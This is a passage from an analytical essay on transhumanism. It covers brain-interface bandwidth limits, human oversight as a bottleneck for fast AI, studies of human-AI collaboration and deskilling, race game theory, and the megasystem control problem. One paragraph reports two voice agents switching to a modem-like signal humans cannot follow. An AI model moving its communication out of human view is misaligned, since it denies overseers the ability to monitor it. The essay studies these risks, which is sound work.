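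At least three companies aim beyond medicine. Neuralink was founded with symbiosis with AI in mind. Merge Labs hopes to build an interface without electrodes in brain tissue, and OpenAI expects such interfaces to let "anyone" interact with AI. Subsense, which Kurzweil joined in September 2026, is developing a nanoparticle interface that would need no surgery. These are stated goals, and the results measured so far come from patients.

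### Ten bits per second

If a healthy person could safely have an interface with millions of channels, how much faster could they communicate with a machine? *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), gives the best-known answer. It estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

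Their method is to count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader can usually guess what comes next. So the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

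How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, since it makes no difference to the text.

Zheng and Meister tested whether slow fingers explain the low rate by looking at competitions that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement. Memory champions learning strings of binary digits manage about 5 bits a second, and professional players of the video game StarCraft about 10. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit over a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of that information.

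Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling of having much more to express than one's mouth can deliver. A person could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to think them all at once, but thinks them one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate that a telephone could handle.

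The same calculation applies to the implants. The language figures below assume five characters a word and one bit a character. The cursor figures come from tests in which people select targets on a screen, so the two are only roughly comparable.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Cursor control, three volunteers with implants, 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Cursor control, Arbaugh, July 2024 | 9.5 |
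| Ordinary mouse use | 8 to 10 |
| Speech implants at 62 to 78 words a minute | 5.2 to 6.5 |
| Skilled typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Clear speech at 160 words a minute | 13 |

Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives the 2017 figures, ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an article on a fan site, gives the figure for Arbaugh, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the figure for an ordinary mouse. Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the record by orders of magnitude. Implants have improved quickly to about the level of a healthy hand, but so far they have not clearly passed it. Zheng and Meister's estimate would predict this result, but it is weak evidence for a ceiling because the devices are new and their makers have been trying to match natural abilities.

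The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that posture alone needs about 465 bits a second. This omission matters a great deal for designing a robotic leg but much less for telling an AI what to do, and Sauerbrei found the case for the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

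The figure of 10 bits a second is also less exact than it looks. Zheng and Meister's table gives 13 bits a second for listening to English but 39 for speech across 17 languages. Much of the gap comes from how far each method allows for the listener's ability to predict what comes next. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, treat the 10-bit figure as contested for similar reasons. If the true value is 40, the typist has some room for improvement, but a machine that handles thousands of bits a second is still far faster.

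One objection is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings might exist and calls its size an open empirical question, but expects strongly diminishing returns from trying to read it. A decoder that reads deeply enough will pick up words the person is about to say, but also words they are reading silently, have considered and rejected, or are trying not to think about. For the output to count as something the person said, they have to select and confirm it, which they can do only as fast as their attention allows. An interface that skipped this step could be much faster, but its output would be a record of the person's mental activity rather than something they chose to say.

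Angle's company, Paradromics, announced a rate of over 200 bits a second in *Think Fast*. The researchers played sounds to sheep and decoded from their brains which sounds they had heard. This measures how much information the device can carry, not how much anyone has to say. Paradromics answers Zheng and Meister by arguing that the brain has no single slow inner area to plug into, so a device has to handle the richer signals elsewhere. That is a fair defence of the product. But even Angle, who has a commercial interest, is sceptical of brain interfaces as a form of transcendence, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may not get past the limit.

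Kurzweil's version also needs information to flow from the cloud into the brain. People read at 28 to 45 bits a second, somewhat faster than they can type, and brain stimulation might speed up some kinds of learning. Jiang doubts that stimulation could install a skill. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, so another person who received it would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether facts might be easier to write into the brain than skills.

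### A fast machine waiting for a slow human

The effect of the speed gap on a joint system can be worked out with made-up but reasonable numbers. Suppose an AI needs 60 minutes for a piece of work, and a person then needs 6 minutes to check it before the next piece can start. Six minutes is time enough to read about 1,400 words at the average speed for non-fiction. If the machine becomes *s* times faster, the time for each piece is

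*T* = 60/*s* + 6.

*T* never falls below 6, however large *s* becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that as one part of a job gets faster, the rest eventually takes up most of the total time.

| Arrangement | Machine (minutes) | Human (minutes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Machine 100 times faster | 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| The same, with a human made twice as fast by an interface | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 |
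| The same, with a human who checks one piece in 100 | 0.6 | 0.06 on average | 0.66 |
| No human | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The person takes up 9% of the time at the start, but 91% once the machine is 100 times faster. Even a remarkable interface that doubled human speed would leave the joint system six times slower than the machine alone. Running many machines at once doesn't help, because one person checking everything can approve only ten pieces of work an hour. The joint system nearly keeps pace only when the person checks 1% of the work, and that doesn't require an implant.

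Human speed also shapes how machines communicate with each other. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents spoke English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a modem-like sound that no human listener could follow. The switch made sense because English is suited to people. Zheng and Meister expect a similar change on the roads. They suggest that when the last human driver retires, engineers can rebuild roads for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and that people should then keep off them, as snails should keep off motorways today.

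### Whether people improve the machine

Speed would matter less if people improved the joint system's work. Reports of successful "human-AI collaboration" often conflate two tests of this. One compares a person who has AI with a person who doesn't, and the other compares the pair with the AI alone. The keep-up argument needs the second comparison because it includes the claim that the leading system will have a use for people.

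Chess used to be the favourite example of humans and computers working better together. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had machines, mainly because the amateurs managed their computers better. For some years a human and an engine together could beat an engine alone. Engines then improved so much that the human could add little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, nearly every game is now a draw.

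Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved deciding. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. Adding people to the AI improved results when people were better at the task to begin with, presumably because they also knew when to overrule the AI. If this pattern holds, people will help on fewer tasks as AI improves.

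Newer experiments with language models point in a similar direction. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and often failed to pick up the model's correct suggestions. They did not know which details to mention, so typing faster would not have helped, though Musk might call this a bandwidth problem. The models dated from 2024, and later ones may well ask better questions, but that would improve the AI's contribution, not the human's.

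The results look better in business. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble work on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. So adding AI raised scores at least as much as adding a human colleague. Once a person had AI, adding a second person made almost no difference on average, although pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas. The experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so we can't tell from it how much the first person contributed.

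In many jobs, a person still knows things the AI can't access, such as what a customer said over lunch. But this advantage depends on those things not being written down, and companies have good reason to write more of them down.

### Reliance, skill and judgement

To remain useful in a joint system, people also have to keep the skills they need to catch its errors. The evidence on this is recent and not all of it is strong, but the findings mostly agree.

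Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the clinics introduced it and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain part of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months.

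Learners may be more exposed, since they have no skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished only slightly sooner, by a margin that could be chance, and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things scored much higher than people who had it write the code.

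Judgement seems to suffer too. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant they could choose to consult. The researchers secretly set the assistant to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with working without AI, people were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Many people passed on whatever answer it gave, and some got puzzles wrong that they would have solved alone.

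People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Becker and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group METR, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date. When METR repeated the exercise with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but METR could not estimate it reliably, partly because many programmers did not want to do certain tasks without AI. Their reluctance also suggests that they had come to rely on it.

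Relying more closely on AI can make people more productive, but it also tends to erode the independent skill that makes them worth consulting. This is a problem for the third premise, that people stay important by joining more closely with AI. It doesn't mean people should avoid AI, since a pilot who rarely flies by hand may still be safer with an autopilot.

### Ability and authority

The most promising reply is that people need not add skill, because they can supply the goals. A patient knows less than the surgeon but decides whether to have the operation, and shareholders who could not run a factory can replace the person who does. These people contribute authority, meaning that they help decide what the system aims at or is allowed to do. The experiments above measure ability, and a person who lowers a team's score may still be the one the team is working for.

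Low bandwidth does not prevent people from directing an AI. At 10 bits a second, one minute of speech carries 600 bits, enough to pick out one of 2⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Jiang also notes that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation, as a person and a well-informed AI increasingly do. For example, "Book somewhere my mother would like" might start hours of work. People also don't need to update their goals at the machine's speed, since their aims change over months and years.

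But if this reply succeeds, it removes the reason to merge. People can set goals and veto plans by talking, typing or voting. The authority of a patient or a shareholder comes from laws and habits that make other people comply, and an implant adds nothing to it. Authority over AI would come from alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour serves the people concerned, and from institutions that can enforce those people's decisions on whoever runs the system.

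A close connection could even weaken the person's authority. If a decoder acts on wishes the person has not confirmed, it becomes hard to say who decided. An interface that writes to the brain might also change what its user wants, and the user would struggle to notice. Torres asks who will own the computers on which digital minds run, and the same question applies to a healthy person's implant. A company that can update or switch off part of someone's thinking has power over that person that no employer has now.

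People with authority over AI also need some ability to judge its work. A patient can refuse an operation but depends on others to say whether the surgeon is competent, usually by getting a second surgeon's opinion. With AI, the second opinion will often come from another AI, which might work well if the two are independent and make different errors. People would still have to understand enough to choose between them when they disagree, and the studies of reliance suggest that this understanding fades without use.

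Competition puts pressure on people's authority as well as on their skill. In the arithmetic above, a company whose staff check one piece in 100 works ten times faster than a company whose staff check everything. The faster company's staff may keep every formal right to intervene but use those rights less each year, which is one route to what researchers call gradual disempowerment. Implants would not change the incentive, because the company would still save time by leaving the staff out.

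## The argument that stopping the evolution of intelligence is futile or dangerous

A company whose staff check a hundredth of an AI's work will outpace one whose staff check everything. Many transhumanists think competition drives AI development as a whole in the same way, so if one developer stops, another will take its place. Some add that trying to stop would do harm. That is a separate claim, since a ban could fail without hurting anyone, or succeed and still be a mistake.

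### The two arguments

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that stopping the evolution of intelligence is both futile and dangerous. It responds to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, which had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The author is almost certainly Giulio Prisco, a physicist and transhumanist whom Mindplex (2024) had announced as its senior editor. The essay shares its main slogan and the phrase "cosmic destiny and duty" with a book review from the previous month, Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025). Prisco lists that review among his own writings in his newsletter, in Turing Church's *Where is AI, and where is it going?* (2025).

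With some help from other writers, the futility argument goes as follows.

1. Many companies, armed forces and governments can develop AI, and some are less cautious than others.
2. They compete, better AI gives an advantage, and the rest copy what works.
3. So anyone who stops loses ground to someone who carries on.
4. Nobody can make all of them stop.
5. Therefore AI will keep developing, whoever drops out.

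The danger argument gives four reasons to think that an attempt to stop would make things worse.

1. If only some obey a ban, the lead passes to the least scrupulous.
2. Making everyone obey would take oppressive surveillance.
3. Only good superintelligence can protect people from bad superintelligence.
4. The progress that people give up would have saved lives.

No single ban could do all of this harm. A ban that the unscrupulous ignore gives them the lead but prevents little of the progress. Deaths may result if a ban does hold up progress, but then stopping wasn't futile. The futility and danger arguments fit together better as a dilemma in which every ban is either evaded or becomes tyrannical, and each outcome needs its own evidence.

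### Losing ground to whoever carries on

Prisco expects nobody to stop because companies see enormous profits in AI, armed forces want to stay ahead of their enemies, and no Western leader will risk falling behind. His evidence is that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause didn't lead to one. That is good evidence that asking isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that laws or treaties would fail, because, as Prisco complains, governments offered no enforceable rules.

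The argument resembles the one for natural selection. Developers differ, some do better than others, and developers copy successful methods, so Lewontin's three conditions for it arguably hold. But what selection favours depends on the environment, and a company's environment includes laws. A drug company that skipped safety trials would save a lot of money and beat its rivals to market if regulators let it sell the drug, but they generally don't, so companies that run the trials aren't at a disadvantage.

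Copying also makes the followers depend on the leader, because a company that imitates doesn't have to find out for itself what works. If the leader stops, the imitators have to do more of their own exploring and will probably slow down too, even if they eventually make the same advances. How much they slow down depends on how far behind they were and how much they were copying.

### How much of the future is fixed

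*The future of AI is already written*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, takes the futility claim furthest. It compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" and argues that people will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever they choose now. As evidence, it cites Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed telephone patents on the same day, and the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both developed intensive agriculture and bureaucratic states after some 10,000 years of separation.

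Examples like these show fairly well that an invention rarely depends on one inventor, but they don't show that it will appear even if people try to prevent it, because nobody was trying to prevent the telephone. They also include only technologies that people did develop. A list of technologies that people could have developed but never did would be a fairer test, though much harder to compile.

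Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a milder case in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*. He treats all technology as one system, the "technium", whose tendencies come partly from physics and partly from its own history. He argues that once the ingredients exist, some kind of telephone is inevitable, but its particular form and the laws and habits around it are not. He thinks bans mostly delay technologies, and that people do better to steer them towards good uses. In 2017, when AI was much weaker, he also doubted that there was any evidence that superhuman AI would arrive soon. So someone can believe that technology has a direction without believing that it leads to superintelligence.

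Accelerationists want to speed up the evolution of intelligence. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a kind of intelligence that builds itself and is indifferent to the people it uses. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, is more optimistic. Its founders think physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that people should help civilisation grow in that direction. It is odd, though, to urge people to speed up something that supposedly nobody can slow down, since if more effort can bring superintelligence sooner, less effort can presumably delay it.

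Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), accepts only part of this argument. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would almost certainly wipe out humanity. Goertzel calls a halt "next to impossible by this point" but also writes that the "future remains unwritten", nearly the reverse of Mechanize's title. He thinks people can still choose how to design these systems, who owns them, and what work they first learn from.

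Goertzel used to be less certain about the destination, too. In his 2004 essay, he wrote that mind and reality might reach the same state after humans whatever anyone did, or that present choices might determine which of many states they reached. He had no idea how likely each possibility was. He added that if the destination were fixed and worse than remaining as we are, people should work to avoid going there at all. That advice would make little sense if avoiding it were impossible.

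In practice, whether people can change the order of inventions matters more than whether they can rule one out forever. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, rejects total determinism and argues that differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, is achievable. If so, people could, for example, have good defences against engineered diseases before they have an AI that can design such diseases. On Mechanize's view, they could not choose which comes first.

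The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, shares much of Mechanize's determinism and is worried because of it. Governments that no longer need their citizens' labour might treat those citizens badly, and keller thinks it would be unwise to rely on either the kindness of rulers or the power of people without economically valuable work.

### "Someone will" and "now"

Mechanize concedes that barriers would "delay the inevitable", and delay is most of what its opponents want. Medicine can't prevent death forever, but few people consider it futile. If researchers need fifteen more years to learn how to control superintelligence, whether it arrives in 2028 or 2043 matters a great deal, even if its arrival is certain.

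Some people accept that superintelligence is coming but draw the opposite conclusion from Prisco's. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people can't prevent it, but according to Axios' *First look* (2026) the group wants to delay it until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked for the prohibition that Prisco attacked to last only until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Those conditions might never be met, but the argument that nobody can stop AI forever does not refute proposals to pause it.

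Someone who thinks stopping the evolution of intelligence is futile can reply that a delay is useful only if everyone observes it, and that competition rules this out. A simple game from game theory helps us judge this reply.

### The race as a game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build superintelligence without knowing what the other will do. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

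| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by building and 3 by stopping. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by stopping. Building is better for A either way, or in game theory terms, building *dominates*. B is in the same position, so both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is a simple version of the futility argument.

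But the payoffs hold only if winning benefits the winner. Yudkowsky and Soares call the contest a "suicide race" and think a lone builder would die along with everyone else. Suppose instead that if anyone builds, everyone gets −5.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | −5, −5 |
| A builds | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

Stopping is now never worse for A than building. It is much better if B stops, and makes no difference if B builds. The two countries may be just as hostile as before, but neither has anything to gain from building anymore.

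Most people's beliefs fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the probability that building leads to the disaster, and suppose that otherwise the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. If B stops, A can expect

4(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 4 − 9*p*

from building, which is less than the 3 it gets from stopping once *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If B builds, A can expect 1 − 6*p* from building and −5*p* from stopping, so building is still slightly better unless disaster is certain.

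If the risk of disaster, *p*, is above 11%, A should stop if B stops and build if B builds. Neither side needs to be forced to give up something it wants, but each needs to be confident enough that the other will stop. A should stop if the chance that B will stop is greater than (1 − *p*)/8*p*. That threshold is one in two when the risk of disaster is 20%, and one in eight when the risk is 50%.

This calculation also assumes that a second project adds no risk to the first. If each project instead carries an independent risk *p*, A raises the total risk by building too. When *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%, A does better to stop even if B builds.

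The payoffs are invented, so the percentages shouldn't be taken seriously. If the disaster counted as −100, which seems closer to how most people feel about extinction, the 11% would fall to about 1%. But the game does show that whether to build depends on how dangerous each side thinks building is, as well as on rivalry.

Real races have more than two players, which makes agreement harder. A developer who puts the risk at 5% will build regardless of what the others do. A more worried rival may then build too, so one optimist can start a race that nobody else wanted. But real players can also watch one another and slow down in stages, which makes trust easier to establish than in a single blind choice. Many people in the industry seem to think they are in this kind of race. Clark describes a 2026 statement in which more than a thousand employees asked the US government to help develop ways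 to pace AI, which they would have little reason to do if they simply wanted to win.

Much of the disagreement over futility is therefore about *p*. The founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, made a similar complaint that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed terrible outcomes were possible and then wrote as if they were likely. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is nearly certain of doom. But a low estimate also needs evidence, and in the game a risk of one in five is enough to make stopping together the better choice.

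Prisco agrees that superintelligence might kill everyone. He compares this to the possibility that a random shooter will kill him tomorrow, which doesn't keep him at home. The comparison works only if the two probabilities are about equally small, and he gives no reason to think they are.

### Outlaws

Prisco writes that if artificial superintelligence is outlawed, "only outlaws will develop it". He expects a Western ban to give China a monopoly, and imagines North Korea, Iran, terrorists and drug cartels developing it in secret. He had already argued in Turing Church's *Let our mind children grow into their cosmic destiny* (2023) that even a worldwide ban would fail, because armed forces and large corporations would continue in secret.

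The worry about China is serious, and a ban that covered only the West would be risky. But Prisco assumes that China's leaders would speed up if the West stopped. Whether they would depends on how dangerous they think AI is, and a government that values control has obvious reasons to fear a machine it can't control.

Prisco's case about criminals is weaker. The slogan comes from the debate about guns, which a criminal can buy or steal one at a time, whereas developing advanced AI has so far required many expensive chips and skilled people. Prisco suggests that criminals might use leaked code, but a ban on developing the most capable systems would leave less code to leak.

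His two Mindplex essays also contradict each other. In September he agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody can solve the alignment problem, because beings much smarter than people "will do what they want". In October he warned of a superintelligence controlled by "bad humans". If nobody can control a superintelligence, bad humans can't either, and it matters much less who builds it first. The outlaw argument therefore works only if alignment is at least partly solvable.

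### Surveillance

Yudkowsky and Soares want treaties that forbid progress towards superintelligence, with military action against violators as a last resort. They would make it illegal to keep nine of the most powerful AI chips in a garage without monitoring. Prisco asks who "the authorities" would be, and doubts that they would be wise or honest. He also thinks the rule would fail, because a very smart person might make a breakthrough with one chip or none.

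How oppressive enforcement has to be depends mostly on how much equipment superintelligence takes. Inspectors could watch a limited number of sites if it takes a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but they would have to watch everybody if it takes one chip. Prisco's lone genius could have a brilliant idea without any chips, but would still need them to train a system. Prisco also attributes AI's momentum to the billions that companies are investing in it, which would be puzzling if a single chip were enough. Still, as chips and methods improve, any given ability takes less equipment, so a ban that starts with light inspections may become more intrusive every year. This seems a better argument against a permanent ban than against a delay.

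Goertzel's machine dictator, "AI Big Brother", is an extreme version of the same problem. He treated it as a real option in 2004, which implied that a lasting halt was possible if people lived under such a dictator. The dictator is also an awkward way to avoid powerful AI, since people would have to build a powerful AI first.

He later objected to control by an elite. In 2015 he criticised proposals to restrict advanced AI to a small group working with government approval or in secret. Ten years later he warned that fear would either drive the work underground, to the least scrupulous people, or let a few companies capture the regulators. These concerns about how governments regulate are realistic, but they apply to almost any strict rule for a valuable technology, including many rules that most people would keep.

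### Good AI against bad AI

Prisco argues that the only workable defence against bad superintelligence is good superintelligence, which could find and neutralise rogue systems. He compares this defence to nuclear deterrence and antivirus software.

Neither comparison helps him much. Deterrence works by making an attacker fear retaliation, not by stopping missiles, so it is little use against someone who can't be identified or doesn't mind dying. Antivirus software does block attacks, but partly by learning from the ones that got through. People can replace an infected laptop, but a defence against a superintelligence that could kill everyone might have to work the first time.

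Good AI could still be very useful for defence, for example by finding weaknesses in software before attackers do. Its value depends on whether defence is easier than attack in each field, and on whether the defenders have the AI first. Goertzel prefers open, decentralised development, arguing that a system with millions of contributors is less likely to pursue one narrow aim, and that open-source software is often safer because many people can examine it. But the outlaws can download open-source software too, so openness gives up the head start that Prisco is counting on.

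### The costs of waiting

Max More, a philosopher who helped found modern transhumanism, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 in response to the precautionary principle, which roughly says that people should hold back from an activity that might cause serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. He thought this ignored the downsides of restrictions. Under his principle, the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, and anyone proposing a restriction should count its downsides, including the benefits people would miss. They should also judge risks by scientific evidence and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm it is meant to prevent.

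More's principle allows restrictions that are in proportion to the risk. Even a small chance of an enormous harm could justify a very strict restriction, so the principle might even support a pause if the evidence of danger were good enough.

Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, applies similar reasoning to that year's open letter, whose signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident its effects would be positive. Bailey thinks this would take nearly perfect foresight, and he would rather learn by trial and error. He recalls failed prophecies to show how poor human foresight is. In 1963 Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, and in 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution reportedly forecast that three quarters of all animal species would be extinct within decades.

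The failed prophecies are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but a limited one, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Learning by trial and error is good advice when errors are small enough to survive, and releasing weaker systems first is a sensible way to keep them small. But people need time between trials to understand what went wrong, which is an argument for going more slowly.

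The investor Marc Andreessen put the cost of waiting most starkly. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 claims that any slowdown in AI will cost lives, and calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. The claim is easy to test with rough numbers. About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.3 billion. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would put an end to all death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives, and a disaster that killed everyone would cost 8.3 billion. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than

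62 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0075,

or three quarters of a percentage point. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the figure falls to less than a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who also counts future generations will set it lower still.

Andreessen is therefore right that delay could lead to a great many deaths, and people who call for a delay should admit it. But even a small gain in safety could outweigh that loss. A delay would be much harder to defend if nobody used it to make AI safer.

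### Forecasts that help themselves come true

In the race game, with a 20% risk of disaster, each country should stop if it thinks the other is at least as likely to stop as to build. Suppose every expert in both countries announces that nobody will ever stop. Each government then thinks the other is less likely to stop and decides to build, so the forecast comes true even though neither the technology nor the danger has changed.

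The people making such forecasts often have something to gain. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, observed in *Noema* magazine that the most vocal predictions of superintelligence come from the people building it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his warning that those who accept AGI as inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built". MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have run on gas but have electric motors because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago. A technology that succeeded through marketing can look inevitable in hindsight.

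Mechanize's business is automating work, so the company benefits if people believe that automation is inevitable. Its founders may still be right, but their confidence alone is weak evidence.

Goertzel also accuses the other side of risking a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thinks that if Yudkowsky and Soares treat beneficial AGI as impossible, people who care about safety will leave the field to those who don't. This could well happen, and it would be a real harm of exaggerating the danger. But fear can also make it easier for rivals to stop together, since in the game, the higher each side estimates the risk, the less confidence it needs in the other. A government that wanted to know whether stopping is futile could begin, without stopping first, by asking its rivals which inspections they would accept.

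## The case for keeping unmerged humans in charge

Much of the argument about racing depends on the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. But many opponents of a merger would object even if everyone survived it, because they think people would lose control of their future or stop being human.

These opponents don't form one movement, and some of them dislike each other. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives the example of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Until a few months earlier, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Broadly, AI ethics deals with harms that companies already cause, such as biased decisions and surveillance, while AI safety deals with the risk of losing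 control of much stronger systems.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Heylighen and Goertzel looked forward to a global brain. The philosopher Susan Schneider also expects one, but thinks it could go badly. She argues from four premises in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024).

1. AI improves until at least one system is "hyperintelligent". Such a system is either superintelligent or a "savant", far better than people at some things and worse at others.
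2. At least one hyperintelligent system becomes a global brain, with a worldwide presence that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in this system by exchanging information with it in both directions.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider's example of a savant is the chatbot, which can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also makes things up. She considered hyperintelligence a fact when she finished the paper in January 2025, and AI has become much more capable since.

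The claim that people are becoming nodes is also easy to accept, because people can be nodes without an implant. Unlike a humidity sensor, which only sends information, a person on social media both sends and receives it. Someone who lingers over an alarming video reveals what holds their attention, and the platform then shows them more of the same, which affects what they do next.

Schneider is least sure about the global brain. She defines it as a system that draws on much of the internet, has many of the human brain's abilities, such as memory and prediction, and adapts through the interactions of its parts, as an economy does. Companies have good reason to build something like this. Alphabet's mail, maps, search and documents are more useful and profitable when they work together, and linking them takes increasingly general AI. Schneider expects a global brain within five to ten years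 if trends continue. She can't rule out that one already exists, since governments may be secretly combining data from such services.

A global brain may be less alarming than it sounds. Schneider doesn't claim that it would be conscious, and her definition covers both a "leashed in" system, which an organisation controls, and an autonomous one, which forms its own goals. If Alphabet linked its services more tightly but kept full control of them, its users might count as part of a global brain, but they would have much the same worries as the customers of any very powerful company. The new danger comes from autonomy, so it matters how a leashed system could become autonomous.

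### When each part is aligned and the whole is not

Schneider and her colleague Kyle Kilian describe the megasystem control problem, which differs from the usual worry that a single AI will outthink its makers. Rival companies and governments build AI systems separately, and each can at best align its own. These systems then interact across the internet, and together they may behave in ways that nobody designed or has the authority to correct. Schneider compares studying one chatbot to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

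Something like this happened in 2011 with very simple programs. Two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a biology book about flies. One program charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, probably because its owner had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each rule made sense alone. Together, in every round, they multiplied the price by

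0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27.

At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million in 52 rounds. The actual price went above $23 million before one of the sellers apparently stepped in.

Neither program malfunctioned, and making them more obedient to their owners wouldn't have helped. But the mistake was easy to spot and fix because both prices were on a public page. Schneider thinks even specialists will struggle to tell where a network of AI services begins and ends, since one app can feed several networks at once. People might then see the harm without knowing which system to switch off.

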